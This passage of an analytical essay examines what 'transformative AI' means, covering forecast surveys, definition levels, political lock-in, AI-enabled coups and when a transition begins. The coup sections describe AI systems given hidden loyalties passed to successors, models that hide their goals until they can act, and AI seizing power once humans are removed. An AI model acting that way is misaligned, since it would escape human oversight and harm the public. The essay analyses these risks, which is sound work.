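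Forecasts differ between the two meanings. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which AI experts rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, a technology of the century, such as electricity; a 24% chance to level 9, a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and an 11% chance to level 10, which is on a par with the rise of humans.

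The same experts put the chance of at least an electricity-sized impact at 70%, and of at least an agriculture-sized one at 35%. A journalist could truthfully report either number as the probability of "transformative AI" by 2040. Even 35% may be too high for Karnofsky's definition, because the level 9 examples in the panel's 2025 results, which Wladawsky-Berger quotes, include the printing press as well as the Industrial Revolution.

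The line between transformative and radically transformative AI also depends on how historians group events. Robert Ayres, whose work Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use, counts five technological transformations since 1770. The first two, the move from water power to coal and the use of steam in textiles and railways, together make up the first industrial revolution. Several transformative changes can therefore add up to a radical one. If AI remade transport in one decade and medicine in the next, the two changes together might match the industrial revolution even if neither did alone.

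### Trouble with potential, breadth and irreversibility

The 2019 levels covered AI that *leads* to a change of a given size. Under the revision, AI needs only the "potential" to do so, which lets people grade a system before its effects arrive. But the definition sets no minimum probability, so people who agree about every fact could still choose different levels. If a 1% chance of causing a new industrial revolution is enough, AI became radically transformative years ago. If the chance has to exceed 50%, the experts in the 2026 survey would on average call AI transformative but not radically so.

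It is also unclear whether a system's potential includes that of its successors. The language models of 2020 could do little useful work, but developers built much better ones on the same principles. To make the grading usable, someone would have to add a probability, a date and an assumption about progress, such as "a better-than-even chance of an electricity-sized effect by 2045, even if nobody improves the system".

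Ranking the levels on a single scale creates another difficulty. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone assume that broader changes also tend to be more extreme, but nuclear weapons are an exception in their own account. In 1945 the bomb suddenly and permanently changed how great powers thought about war, though it affected far fewer parts of life than electricity did. It therefore belongs at the lowest level, alongside any modest but permanent change in a single important industry.

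A full-scale nuclear war would have put nuclear weapons on the highest level, which suggests a distinction between breadth of use and breadth of effect. Convergence Analysis describes a scenario in which someone uses AI to create and spread a virus that kills nearly everyone, a narrow use that affects every part of life. If breadth means breadth of effect, most narrowly used technologies with extreme consequences belong on the highest level. The exceptions are those whose extreme effects stay within one area, such as AI that did a century's worth of mathematics in a year without changing much else.

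Broad but trivial changes cause the opposite problem. If every office permanently adopted one format for giving instructions to AI agents, the change would be like the QWERTY keyboard: irreversible and nearly universal, but hardly important. It might still qualify for the middle level, which has no explicit minimum for how much each part of life must change. The 2019 draft also had a dimension called "fundamentality", which measured how far a change alters the basic ways in which people live, work and organise themselves. The scheme is weaker without this dimension, which would have ruled out the keyboard.

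Irreversibility is hard to judge early, at least when a change consists of habits and equipment. Governments phased out leaded petrol, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Yet an observer in the 1970s might well have called leaded petrol practically irreversible, because almost all the world's petrol contained lead by then and carmakers and refineries had built their products around it. Changes in knowledge are easier to judge, as in 1945, when it was clear that physicists would not forget how to build an atomic bomb.

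AI can reach the highest level, radically transformative AI, either by causing radical changes in measures of human progress or by reversing trends that people had thought practically irreversible. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that it might erase, or else deepen, the inequalities left by colonialism. If a later technology can undo what an earlier one locked in, "practically irreversible" has to mean irreversible with the means available at a particular time.

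### A diluted word

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI, has recorded an audio version of *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* for its students. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, Maas's survey of terms from the Institute for Law & AI, gives "radically transformative AI" its own entry and lists the middle-level definition as one of six for "transformative AI", alongside Karnofsky's and Cotra's.

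Writers who cite the paper tend to borrow a phrase without adopting its levels. Convergence Analysis kept the irreversibility and breadth of the middle level but used the agricultural and industrial revolutions as its benchmark, which merges the middle level with the highest. An earlier working definition by Maas, in *Components of Strategic Clarity*, similarly combines "extreme and practically irreversible effects" with disruption comparable to the industrial revolution, and calls the result simply transformative AI. *Beyond the AI Hype*, a Centre for Future Generations report for European policymakers, mentions the levels but uses Dafoe's broader wording because the literature is so unclear.

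Gruetzemacher, who co-wrote the paper, uses the terms most faithfully. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a policy game in which teams play governments and AI companies racing towards radically transformative AI.

Meanwhile, the word "transformative" on its own has kept losing force. In *Can transformative AI shape a new age for our civilization?*, López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente (2024) treat transformative AI as something that may never arrive, but in the same introduction they call existing AI "one of the most transformative forces" in modern civilisation. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) puts "general-purpose technology" and "Industrial Revolution" under one heading, although the levels were meant to separate them.

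*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) sets a higher bar, under which language models that read and write as well as people and translate poetry expertly would not count as transformative AGI. In a comment reproduced in *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, Garfinkel says "TAI" is "often used confusingly", because people sometimes mean a particular system and sometimes a general state of the world. The post itself advises against using the term with non-specialist audiences, who are likely to hear it as jargon.

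Some people have argued that "radically transformative AI" should replace "transformative AI" as the name for Karnofsky's concept, because the meaning of "transformative" has weakened. Linguists call this semantic bleaching. "Terrific", for example, once meant terrifying and now means very good. The longer name would be harder to confuse with office software, but advertisers can add "radically" too, and a decade of forecasts already uses the shorter name. Naming the comparison, as in "an electricity-sized effect", would be clearer than either term.

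### Which levels AI had reached by late 2026

Read literally, the revised definitions almost certainly cover AI in late 2026, because it has the potential to change society as much as electricity did. In 2021, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wondered whether widespread use of the AI of that time would be enough, and they named larger language models as one plausible quick route to transformative AI. Asking which changes have actually happened is more informative than asking whether AI meets the definition.

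The lowest level requires a practically irreversible change in one important domain, and computer programming is the best candidate. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched its survey in April 2026, the best AI models could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person an hour and a half. The median expert expected that task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A model from Anthropic reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. By November, METR had measured public models completing tasks of up to 27 hours with 50% reliability. If METR is right about how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic, working practices have changed as well as test scores.

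The change in programming would also be very hard to undo. Anyone can download capable models whose developers have published the trained parameters, and copies are already on computers all over the world. If every AI company closed tomorrow, programmers could still use them. Programming is a smaller domain than warfare, but it seems important enough because so much of the economy runs on software. On this evidence, AI has reached the lowest level, narrowly transformative AI.

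Research mathematics may be a second case, since AI has solved long-standing open problems in the field. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize. Mathematicians can't unlearn a proof, but mathematics alone is less obviously an "important domain" than warfare is.

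AI has not yet reached the middle level. The median expert in Tetlock and Karger's panel expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, roughly four times the 2025 level, which implies that the 2025 level was under 5%. AI's measured effect on productivity was still small in mid-2026. The best evidence against this view is a 2024 Ipsos poll, cited by Centre for Future Generations, in which half of respondents said that AI products had already profoundly changed their lives. However, respondents may describe even modest changes, such as having a better phone, as profound.

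A rough way to check how transformative a technology has been is to imagine that it suddenly disappeared. If AI disappeared, programmers and many office workers would have a very difficult year, but farms, hospitals and power stations would run much as they did in 2022. Most of these would stop within days if they lost electricity instead.

Electricity has an advantage in this comparison because it has had well over a century to spread. Thomas Edison opened a commercial power station in New York in 1882, and four years later hardly anyone had electric light at home. Four years after the release of ChatGPT, more than a billion people use AI. AI is therefore well ahead of where electricity was at a similar age. Experts have also become more confident that AI will match the impact electricity has had since. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the share of experts who thought "technology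 of the century" the most likely outcome for 2040 rose from 38% in 2025 to 53% in 2026.

Nothing yet suggests that AI is radically transformative, the highest of the three levels. Project Syndicate's *Our AI Near-Future*, a commentary from December 2024, describes the world as two years into a transformation as important as the first Industrial Revolution. That may prove right, but someone might have made a similar claim about steam in 1771, two years after James Watt patented his engine, and no evidence available then could have settled it. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues that disputes over whether AGI will be transformative are philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technology more than disagreements about the machines. This fits the highest level better than the lower two, where one can count working hours and completed tasks.

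### Whether the lower levels must come first

In 2019 Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that AI would probably pass through the lower levels before becoming radically transformative. They observed that radical transformations had always followed the invention of a merely transformative technology, such as domesticated crops or steam power. They considered a "radical shift" that skipped the lower levels very unlikely. An example would be a secret research project that makes a single breakthrough and deploys it without any smaller warning beforehand. In the revision they treat the likelihood of such a shift as an open question that researchers have neglected.

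Two revolutions are a small sample, and lower levels of transformation don't reliably lead to higher ones. Nuclear weapons transformed warfare but did not directly produce a broader transformation. An earlier stage also doesn't always give much warning. In 1810, steam barely affected British productivity. A careful observer would have seen steam pumps in mines and steam engines in some mills, and would probably have called steam narrowly transformative at most.

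Radically transformative AI, by definition, also meets the criteria for transformative AI, so if its effects spread gradually, they would be transformative before they were radically transformative. How long that middle stage would last is uncertain. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone expected AI to spread much faster than electricity, because so many existing information technologies can incorporate it. Even if the change stopped at the middle stage, employers might have too little time to find new work for the people whose tasks AI had taken over.

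The middle stage could be especially short if AI's main early effect is on programming. Lifland and colleagues, who expect AI to automate AI research in 2027, describe how transforming one domain could lead to far more capable systems before hospitals or farms have had much time to change. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that institutions determine the pace of change, the middle stage could last for decades. Governments could then learn from disruptions on the scale of electricity before facing anything larger, whereas a short middle stage would leave them with only the experience of software companies to guide their preparations for the largest change.

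Events at a lower level might also determine whether AI ever becomes radically transformative. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising, who ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, concluded that AI can be dramatically destabilising well before it becomes radically transformative. Races often split the players into national blocs, and the losing side used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Because the facilitators helped to design the game, its results are weak evidence about real governments. But a war or treaty over merely transformative AI could plausibly delay radically transformative AI for a long time.

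## Whether surveillance, weapons and lasting political control count

AI could change who holds power without making the economy grow faster. Karnofsky allowed for this in his AI-technology test, which mentions surveillance and autonomous weapons, but he didn't commit himself on particular cases. He wrote that whether a dramatic leap in surveillance was transformative would depend on "the details of how it played out". For example, one police force might use cameras and software to find stolen cars, while another used the same equipment to arrest everyone who had walked past a protest. Karnofsky did not list the details that matter, so readers have to infer them from the comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

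### The argument for counting political change

The argument for including political and military effects runs:

1. Karnofsky chose the agricultural and industrial revolutions as his yardstick because he believed they brought "fundamental, permanent changes in the nature of civilization".
2. Political order and the balance of military power are part of the nature of civilisation.
3. AI could change political order or military power fundamentally and permanently, even at ordinary rates of economic growth.
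4. AI that did so would therefore be transformative.

The second step has some historical support. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, studies how long advanced AI could keep a society's institutions and values unchanged. It suggests that farming probably changed political values as well as political systems, by making people more willing to accept hierarchy. Two of Muehlhauser's six measures of the Industrial Revolution, war-making capacity and democracy, are also about power. War-making capacity is one of only two measures that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone chart in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*.

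In both the agricultural and industrial revolutions, politics changed alongside the way people produced food and goods. No purely political change has been as large, so the argument depends mainly on whether AI could cause one that is.

### Why political change might not qualify

Political regimes rarely last. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. If a regime has a 5% chance of falling each year, it lasts 20 years on average, and its chance of surviving a century is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, it would need an annual risk of about 0.07%. AI would therefore have to remove nearly every cause of a regime's fall and keep doing so for centuries.

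Power also changes hands often, but hardly anyone ranks these changes with the invention of farming. The Mongols conquered much of Eurasia in the thirteenth century, and most of Europe's colonies became independent within a few decades of 1945. These events changed the lives of hundreds of millions of people, but the new rulers, like the old ones, needed soldiers willing to fight, officials willing to carry out orders, and people to tax. If AI freed rulers from those needs, it would change the conditions under which every later government operated, a much larger change than replacing one government with another.

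There is also a risk that "transformative" comes to mean only "very important". AI-written propaganda might swing an election and change a country's policies for a decade, but that would not be a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that AI surveillance might irreversibly strengthen authoritarian governments' ability to suppress dissent, and that whether it did would depend more on politics than on technology. They still judged that such effects "fall far short" of Karnofsky's standard. But later in their paper, they acknowledged that the effects could be much wider if surveillance led to robust authoritarianism, or if autonomous weapons led to an unprecedented war between great powers.

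The term keeps its meaning if political changes must be as broad and lasting as economic ones to count. A reasonable minimum is that the change affects most of the world's people, alters how they live or what they can decide, and lasts for many generations. This excludes the election, nearly all coups and most wars.

### Replacing the people rulers depend on

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar observe in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators need other people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can ignore an order, and workers can strike. If AI systems and robots did all these jobs and obeyed one person, that person would no longer need human cooperation.

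One of their scenarios begins during a crisis with a rival country. Military officials hurry to buy robots that can replace soldiers, and the head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first if they conflict. Some of the robots later carry out an illegal order, and the head of state uses them to seize power. Strikes then have little effect because machines can do the strikers' work, and the new ruler can also replace the allies who helped with the coup.

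The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might tell its AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into their successors, which would pass it on to later systems, including some that an army buys. Researchers have already built demonstration models that hide their goals until they have a chance to act on them.

*Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. It still treats them as a serious danger, because past coups needed many human supporters and future ones might not. But it says that seizing one government falls far short of controlling the world. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and rival AI developers might catch up with the leader before it could take advantage of its position.

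A ruler who replaces people with AI also has to trust the AI. A commenter in *AI-enabled coups*, an online discussion of the report, argues that such a coup would make it very easy for AI systems with goals of their own to take over, since few humans would be left to control them. Forethought accepts that the coup might succeed only until the AI systems seized power for themselves. This risk gives a would-be dictator a strong reason to hesitate, but it does little to show that the result would not be transformative, since rule by AI systems would be at least as large a change as rule by one person.

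### Cheap monitoring

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, describes revolt as the population's last resort. Governments respond to the public partly because they fear unrest, and the paper suggests that a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it puts pressure on the government.

Large groups are especially vulnerable to monitoring because one careless member can expose everyone. Suppose the police have a 1% chance each month of detecting any given member of a conspiracy, independently of the others. With 20 members, the monthly chance of detecting at least one is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. If software raises the chance for each person to 10%, the chance for the group rises to 88%. A conspiracy of two would then face a 19% risk, about the same as the group of 20 faced before.

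Cheap monitoring does more to prevent mass movements than to prevent small plots, and AI may also help small groups do more damage. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a forum post from May 2026, argues that Claude Mythos makes some kinds of coup more plausible by reducing the number of people needed to cause targeted disruption. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous to release publicly. If many groups had systems like this, rulers might be less secure than they are now. Monitoring makes a regime durable only if the regime's AI remains much better than its opponents'.

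### Preserving a regime's goals

Even a ruler without rivals eventually dies, and successors may want something else. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. These claims are compatible because a dictator can fall to a rival who keeps the same ideology. Longer lives alone would therefore do little to keep individual rulers in power permanently, but AI might preserve a regime's ideology.

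A written constitution can't explain how its founders would have judged a problem they never imagined. An AI system could spend years discussing such cases with the founders and then answer questions on their behalf indefinitely. To guard against damage, the regime could keep copies in many places and follow the majority. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that most of them are wrong is

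3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03%. With five copies it is about 0.001%.

This works well for damaged data, because errors on separate computers are mostly independent, but less well for judgements, because copies of one system could all misunderstand a new situation in the same way. The systems' values might also change as they learned about the world, as people's do. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions, such as giving the copies different backgrounds and restoring an unchanged early version for each important decision. In the extreme case, a regime could forbid any line of thought that might change its values, which would end progress in philosophy.

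They think their arguments about storing information and defending a dominant regime are solid. They are less certain that AI could be given the right goals and kept loyal to them, because nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Leaving aside the possibility of meeting aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

Finnveden and colleagues claim that this is feasible but say little about how likely anyone is to do it. They also assume that a regime already has uncontested military and economic dominance when they argue that it could fend off all challengers. Critics can accept their claims about error correction and still doubt that any government or alliance of governments will achieve such dominance.

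Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a society could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could give up economic growth and new technology altogether. AI could cause one of the most lasting political changes in history by helping to hold growth at zero. This most secure version of their scenario would therefore fall far short of the growth definition.

### Losing control without a coup

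Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence gradually, even if nobody set out to seize power. Governments now have a financial reason to keep citizens healthy and educated, because they then do more work and pay more tax. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, that reason would disappear. Elections might continue, but officials would increasingly rely on AI to draft laws, interpret them and carry them out.

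Davidson, who co-wrote the report on coups, replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the most convincing versions of this story end in a more familiar way, either with AI systems that don't do what people want or with power held by a small number of people. He finds it hard to see how the few dozen people in charge of the leading governments and AI companies could all lose power if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. He guesses that this is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

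Formal authority doesn't guarantee real influence, however. British tax officials collect money in the name of a king who has no say in how the government spends it. This example also supports Davidson in one respect, because English kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed.

Their disagreement about who would end up in control matters little for the definition of transformative AI. If most people permanently lost their influence over government, the change would be enormous whether power passed to machines or to a few dozen humans. Davidson's more relevant objection is that a gradual loss of influence might be easier to reverse than a coup, because people would have time to understand the problem and respond, perhaps with the help of AI.

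### Four hard cases

These cases show how much depends on the measure one uses. None of them requires the economy to grow ten times faster.

| Case | Changes how most people live? | Lasts? | Transformative under Karnofsky's one-sentence definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI weapons with effects like those of nuclear weapons since 1945 | Not much | Yes | Probably not |
| A permanent world dictatorship at ordinary growth | Yes, at least politically | Yes | Yes, if AI keeps it in power |
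| A decisive military lead lasting ten years | Possibly | No | Not by itself |
| Human extinction caused by AI | Completely | Yes | Yes, if an ending can be a "transition" |

AI weapons that changed war as permanently as the atomic bomb did, but changed daily life as little, would probably fall short of Karnofsky's standard. The main difficulty in judging this is that the bomb's largest effect may have been to deter a third world war. If it did, it changed the course of hundreds of millions of lives, though nobody can identify a particular life it saved. Nuclear weapons would also look far more important if one measured only war-making capacity, which rises when a country acquires a weapon even if it never uses it, but a larger arsenal alone should not count as a transition.

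Suppose one government takes control of the world and uses AI to make itself impossible to remove, while the economy continues to grow by 3% a year. It is hard to think of a more permanent and fundamental political change, yet the tenfold-growth definition excludes it, as it excludes the slow drift of values that Karnofsky's critic described.

A permanent global dictatorship might seem less dramatic to many of the people living under it. 80,000 Hours estimates that almost six billion people, roughly three-quarters of humanity, already live in countries without free and fair elections. Dictatorship would not be new to them, but no foreign country could offer refuge or set a different example, and nobody could expect the regime to fall. The case for calling it transformative therefore rests mainly on its permanence.

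AI also has to be the main driver of the transition. If a government conquered the world with ordinary armies and only later used AI to secure its position, AI would still meet this condition, because it would have made permanent a conquest that might otherwise have lasted decades.

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Suppose AI gave a country a much greater military advantage for ten years, after which its rivals caught up and international politics returned roughly to its earlier state. This could matter a great deal to everyone alive at the time, but it would be closer to a war or a short-lived empire than to the spread of farming.

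But the country might not let its advantage expire. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a country or company at the technological frontier could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance by claiming untapped sources of power, filing patents on an unprecedented scale, or shaping international rules in its favour while others were too weak to object. If this worked, AI would have precipitated a lasting transition even though the military lead was brief. Two ten-year leads could therefore look identical in their fifth year but deserve different labels, which supports Karnofsky's caution about how things play out.

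**Human extinction** would exceed both revolutions in size and permanence. It may not count as a "transition", since that word usually implies that people go on to live in the new state of affairs. But Karnofsky's list of potentially transformative developments included pandemics, so he evidently did not limit the idea to changes that leave a flourishing civilisation behind. Finnveden and colleagues also count extinction as a case of lock-in, because it settles an important and previously uncertain feature of the future.

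The more detailed 2016 definition treats extinction inconsistently. Autonomous weapons that killed everyone would pass the AI-technology test. But if AI designed a virus that killed everyone, the AI would fail the research test if read literally, because nobody would be left to make the virus "widely credited" as the driver of a transition. This is a flaw in the wording and hardly a reason to exclude the case.

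### Good and bad outcomes under one name

Karnofsky's definition covers good and bad transitions, so an AI system that ended poverty could be transformative, and so could one that helped a tyrant rule forever.

Dafoe's definition covers political cases more explicitly, because it lists power alongside welfare and wealth. A world dictatorship would clearly qualify. The ten-year military lead probably would too, because Dafoe's wording doesn't require the change to last. People mainly worried about the abuse of power may prefer this definition, though it is vague about what counts as radical.

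Neutrality is useful partly because people disagree about which outcomes are good. Kulveit and colleagues fear that humans will hand more and more decisions to AI. Davidson thinks that refusing to do so could be a grave mistake if the AI were well designed, since humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. They could agree that the same handover was transformative while disagreeing about whether it was good.

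The same is true of lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it might be good to protect some basic human rights for a very long time, or to let an institution change only through democratic voting and moral reflection. Some stability may even be necessary to stop a later group from making worse values permanent.

The disadvantage is that a forecast of transformative AI combines outcomes that call for opposite responses. If someone gives transformative AI a 50% chance by 2040, almost all of that probability could come from outcomes like cures and cheap energy, or from outcomes like dictatorship and extinction. A government would want to speed up the first kind and prevent the second, so it needs a separate estimate for each.

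### How far AI had changed political control by 2026

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems that enable authoritarian practices in different kinds of state. It finds that certain choices recur whatever the form of government, including relying heavily on automation, merging large databases, and leaving gaps in oversight. These choices can strengthen a government's power to coerce people, help it act against dissent before it occurs, and make officials less accountable. The systems are not necessarily very accurate or advanced.

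This is good evidence that governments can misuse AI before AGI exists. It is much weaker evidence of a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution, because a government can use software to strengthen an old form of control without making that control permanent. The study treats the danger as one that better rules and oversight could still reduce.

The abilities described in the report on coups also exist only in part. In April 2025, Forethought wrote that the danger depended on AI far more capable than the systems of that time. AI has since become much better at work done on computers, including hacking. But replacing an army also requires robots that can do soldiers' physical work, and the report says this will take significant technical progress. It cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. Even at that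 price, they would be of little use to a ruler until they could do tasks like guarding a building or repairing a truck without human help.

AI might one day make governments less dependent on people, but it has not done so yet. Probably no government could survive for a month if its soldiers, police and officials all stopped obeying orders.

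## When the transition begins and whether it could be recognised in advance

AI has not yet transformed politics or the economy, but a transition might already have begun. "Transformative AI arrives in 2035" could refer to at least four dates:

- **The system exists.** Someone has built AI that is able to bring about the transition.
- **The outcome is practically certain.** Nothing that anyone is likely to do would now prevent it.
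- **The effects show up in statistics.** Output, productivity or some other measure clearly breaks from its earlier path.
- **Historians agree.** People looking back accept that a transition took place and that AI caused it.

These dates can be many decades apart, as they were for steam power in Britain.

| Date | Steam in Britain |
|---|---|
| The system exists | 1712 (Newcomen's engine) or 1776 (the first of Watt's engines in commercial use) |
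| The outcome is practically certain | 1810, on Muehlhauser's suggestion |
| The effects show up in statistics | 1830–1850, when steam first added more than a trace to productivity growth |
| Historians agree | The 1880s, when "industrial revolution" became a standard term |

The dates need not come in this order. If companies already had the money, chips and methods to make a transformative system inevitable, the outcome could be practically certain before anyone had built the system.

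Forecasters who seem to disagree about when transformative AI will arrive may be dating different events. If one predicts 2030, meaning when the system is developed, and another predicts 2045, meaning when growth visibly jumps, they could be imagining the same future.

### The claim about 1810

Muehlhauser's suggestion that the industrial revolution's impact was essentially guaranteed by 1810 concerns the second date. He gave no evidence for that year. "Guaranteed" presumably means very probable, perhaps 95% or more. We can't measure such a probability because we can't rerun history, but we can ask what could have stopped industrialisation after 1810.

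By then, no single disaster would have erased the technology. Watt's patent had expired in 1800, so anyone could build his engine, and Richard Trevithick had run a steam locomotive on rails in 1804. Samuel Slater had copied English spinning machinery in Rhode Island, and William Cockerill was building textile machines in what is now Belgium. Even if Napoleon had conquered Britain, factories would probably have kept spreading somewhere.

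Most of what made the later growth so large, including public steam railways, cheap steel and electric power, came after 1810. If the full impact was guaranteed by then, it was because people had become reliably good at inventing things. That is harder to establish than the existence of an engine, since the Dutch Republic had also grown earlier and its growth had faded.

So 1810 is a reasonable guess for when the spread of factories became hard to stop, but a much weaker one for when a roughly thirtyfold rise in income became certain. A historian who stresses the new culture of invention might choose 1750, and one who stresses railways and steel might choose 1860. If experts with two centuries of hindsight can differ by that much, people living through an AI transition are unlikely to identify the equivalent date at the time.

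### What people noticed at the time

The leading economists of the period did not foresee sustained growth. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in March 1776, the same month that one of Watt's first engines began operating at a colliery. Smith showed how dividing the work in a pin factory could multiply output, but he also thought that a country could eventually become as rich as its soil, climate and situation allowed, and would then grow no richer.

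In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that population would always tend to outgrow the food supply, so ordinary people could not stay much above subsistence for long. In 1817 David Ricardo expected farmers to bring worse and worse land into use as the population grew, which would make food more expensive and reduce profits until investment eventually stopped. Ricardo took machines seriously enough to add a chapter in 1821 conceding that they could harm workers, but he still expected growth to end.

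These theories were sensible because they fitted nearly everything that had happened before. Malthus described the pre-industrial world quite well just as Britain was leaving it. Anyone who now relies on a model fitted to the past 150 years of steady growth risks missing a similar change.

People closer to the factories noticed more. The Luddites were breaking textile machines by 1811, and in 1814 the statistician Patrick Colquhoun wrote that he was astonished at how far British manufacturing had progressed over the previous thirty years. They could see that particular industries were changing in important ways, but not that the change would spread to nearly all of them.

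The earliest known use of the phrase "industrial revolution" is in a 1799 letter by the French diplomat Louis-Guillaume Otto. The economist Jérôme-Adolphe Blanqui used it in 1837 and Friedrich Engels in 1845. But it became common in English only after the historian Arnold Toynbee's lectures on the subject appeared in 1884, about fifty years after the period they described had ended.

Wages were an especially poor guide. The economic historian Robert Allen calls the early nineteenth century "Engels' pause". By the estimates he uses, British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Britain also had no national accounts and did not hold a census until 1801. Governments today would have far better data, so they should notice a change in the economy sooner.

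### Electric motors and the J-curve

Better data do not help if the productivity gains themselves come late. The economic historian Paul David studied such a delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In 1899, 17 years after Edison opened his power station, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories. Their share took roughly another two decades to reach half. David remarked that an observer in 1900 could have seen dynamos everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

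Owners had good reason to wait, because switching early meant scrapping steam engines and waterwheels that still worked. The large gains that Narayanan describes came only when they replaced the overhead shafts and belts with a separate motor for each machine. Factories could then be lighter, single-storey buildings, with machines arranged in the order of the work, and a fault in one place no longer stopped everything else. When this design spread in the 1920s, annual productivity growth in American manufacturing rose by about five percentage points, and David attributed roughly half of that rise to the growth in electric motors.

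Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain such delays more generally with what they call the **productivity J-curve**. Companies that adopt a new technology spend heavily on retraining and reorganising, but statisticians mostly don't count the results as output. Measured productivity therefore dips or stagnates first and rises later, like the letter J.

Imagine a firm with 100 employees and $10 million in sales that assigns ten employees to redesign its work around AI for a year. Sales fall to $9 million, so measured productivity falls by 10%. This understates the firm's output, because the ten employees have built something valuable that isn't counted in sales. The next year all 100 return to normal work, and the new methods raise sales to $11.5 million. Measured productivity rises by 28% that year, which overstates the improvement, since it is only 15% above its original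 level.

Brynjolfsson thinks the United States may have reached the upward part of the curve. Fortune (2026) reports his estimate that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade, and his view that the economy is entering a "harvest phase". He cautioned that it would take several more periods of growth to confirm a lasting trend.

The J-curve is of limited use for forecasting because disappointing productivity figures fit it as well as good ones do. Flat productivity might mean that companies are preparing for large gains, or that they are wasting their money. One way to tell is to compare early adopters with similar companies. If large gains are coming, the early adopters should pull ahead before the whole economy speeds up.

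### Watching the temperature of the water

If the effects of transformative AI appear late, forecasters might do better to track its causes. Karnofsky (2021), in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, doubts that such AI will feel "on the way" long before it arrives. He compares it to water heated from 70°F to 150°F, which shows no sign of bubbling, although someone with a thermometer can predict that it will boil at 212°F.

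His other example is COVID-19. In January 2020 there were few cases, and nothing in daily life suggested that schools would soon close and hospitals fill up. But infections were growing exponentially, and some people extrapolated correctly from that.

Karnofsky rejects the most obvious trend to follow, which is how impressive AI is, because AI may not gain abilities in the order that people do. Computers beat the world chess champion in 1997, long before they could reliably tell cats from dogs. Instead of passing a primary-school science exam, then a secondary-school exam, and eventually earning a doctorate, AI might match the brains of insects, then mice, then monkeys. In that case, it could show little scientific ability until shortly before it reached human level. Researchers also disagree about how impressive each new result is, as Cotra had found.

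Expert surveys don't solve this problem. In a 2017 survey of 352 AI researchers, the median estimate for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was about 2061. Researchers who were asked instead when every occupation could be automated gave a median of about 2138. The two events are nearly the same, so Karnofsky suspected that the respondents had not thought very hard. He preferred to track inputs such as the size and cost of AI models, as Cotra had done.

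People can use a thermometer to predict when water will boil only because they already know the boiling point. Epidemiologists similarly knew roughly how many patients a hospital could hold. But nobody knows what level of computing power or ability would set off a transition, and Cotra estimated that level from disputed comparisons with the brain.

If AI capabilities grow fast enough, a large uncertainty about the level needed for the transition becomes a much smaller uncertainty about its date. In late 2026, public models could complete 27-hour software tasks with a 50% success rate. If that length doubled every four months, models would reach a month of work (167 hours) after about 10 months, a year of work (2,000 hours) after about 25, and a ten-year project after about 38. The ten-year project is 120 times as long as the month of work, but models would reach it only a little over two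 years later.

A more serious possibility is that no level on this scale is enough. AI that could finish any software project might still lack the judgement, robots or legal permission needed to transform the economy. The threshold may also depend on local conditions. AI that transformed a country with many robots and permissive laws might change much less elsewhere. Trends in ability are therefore good evidence about when systems will exist, but weaker evidence about the other three dates.

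### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs in the economy of a "singularity", a point after which advances in computing make growth accelerate sharply. He set the threshold at 20% growth a year, which is also the lower end of Cotra's range.

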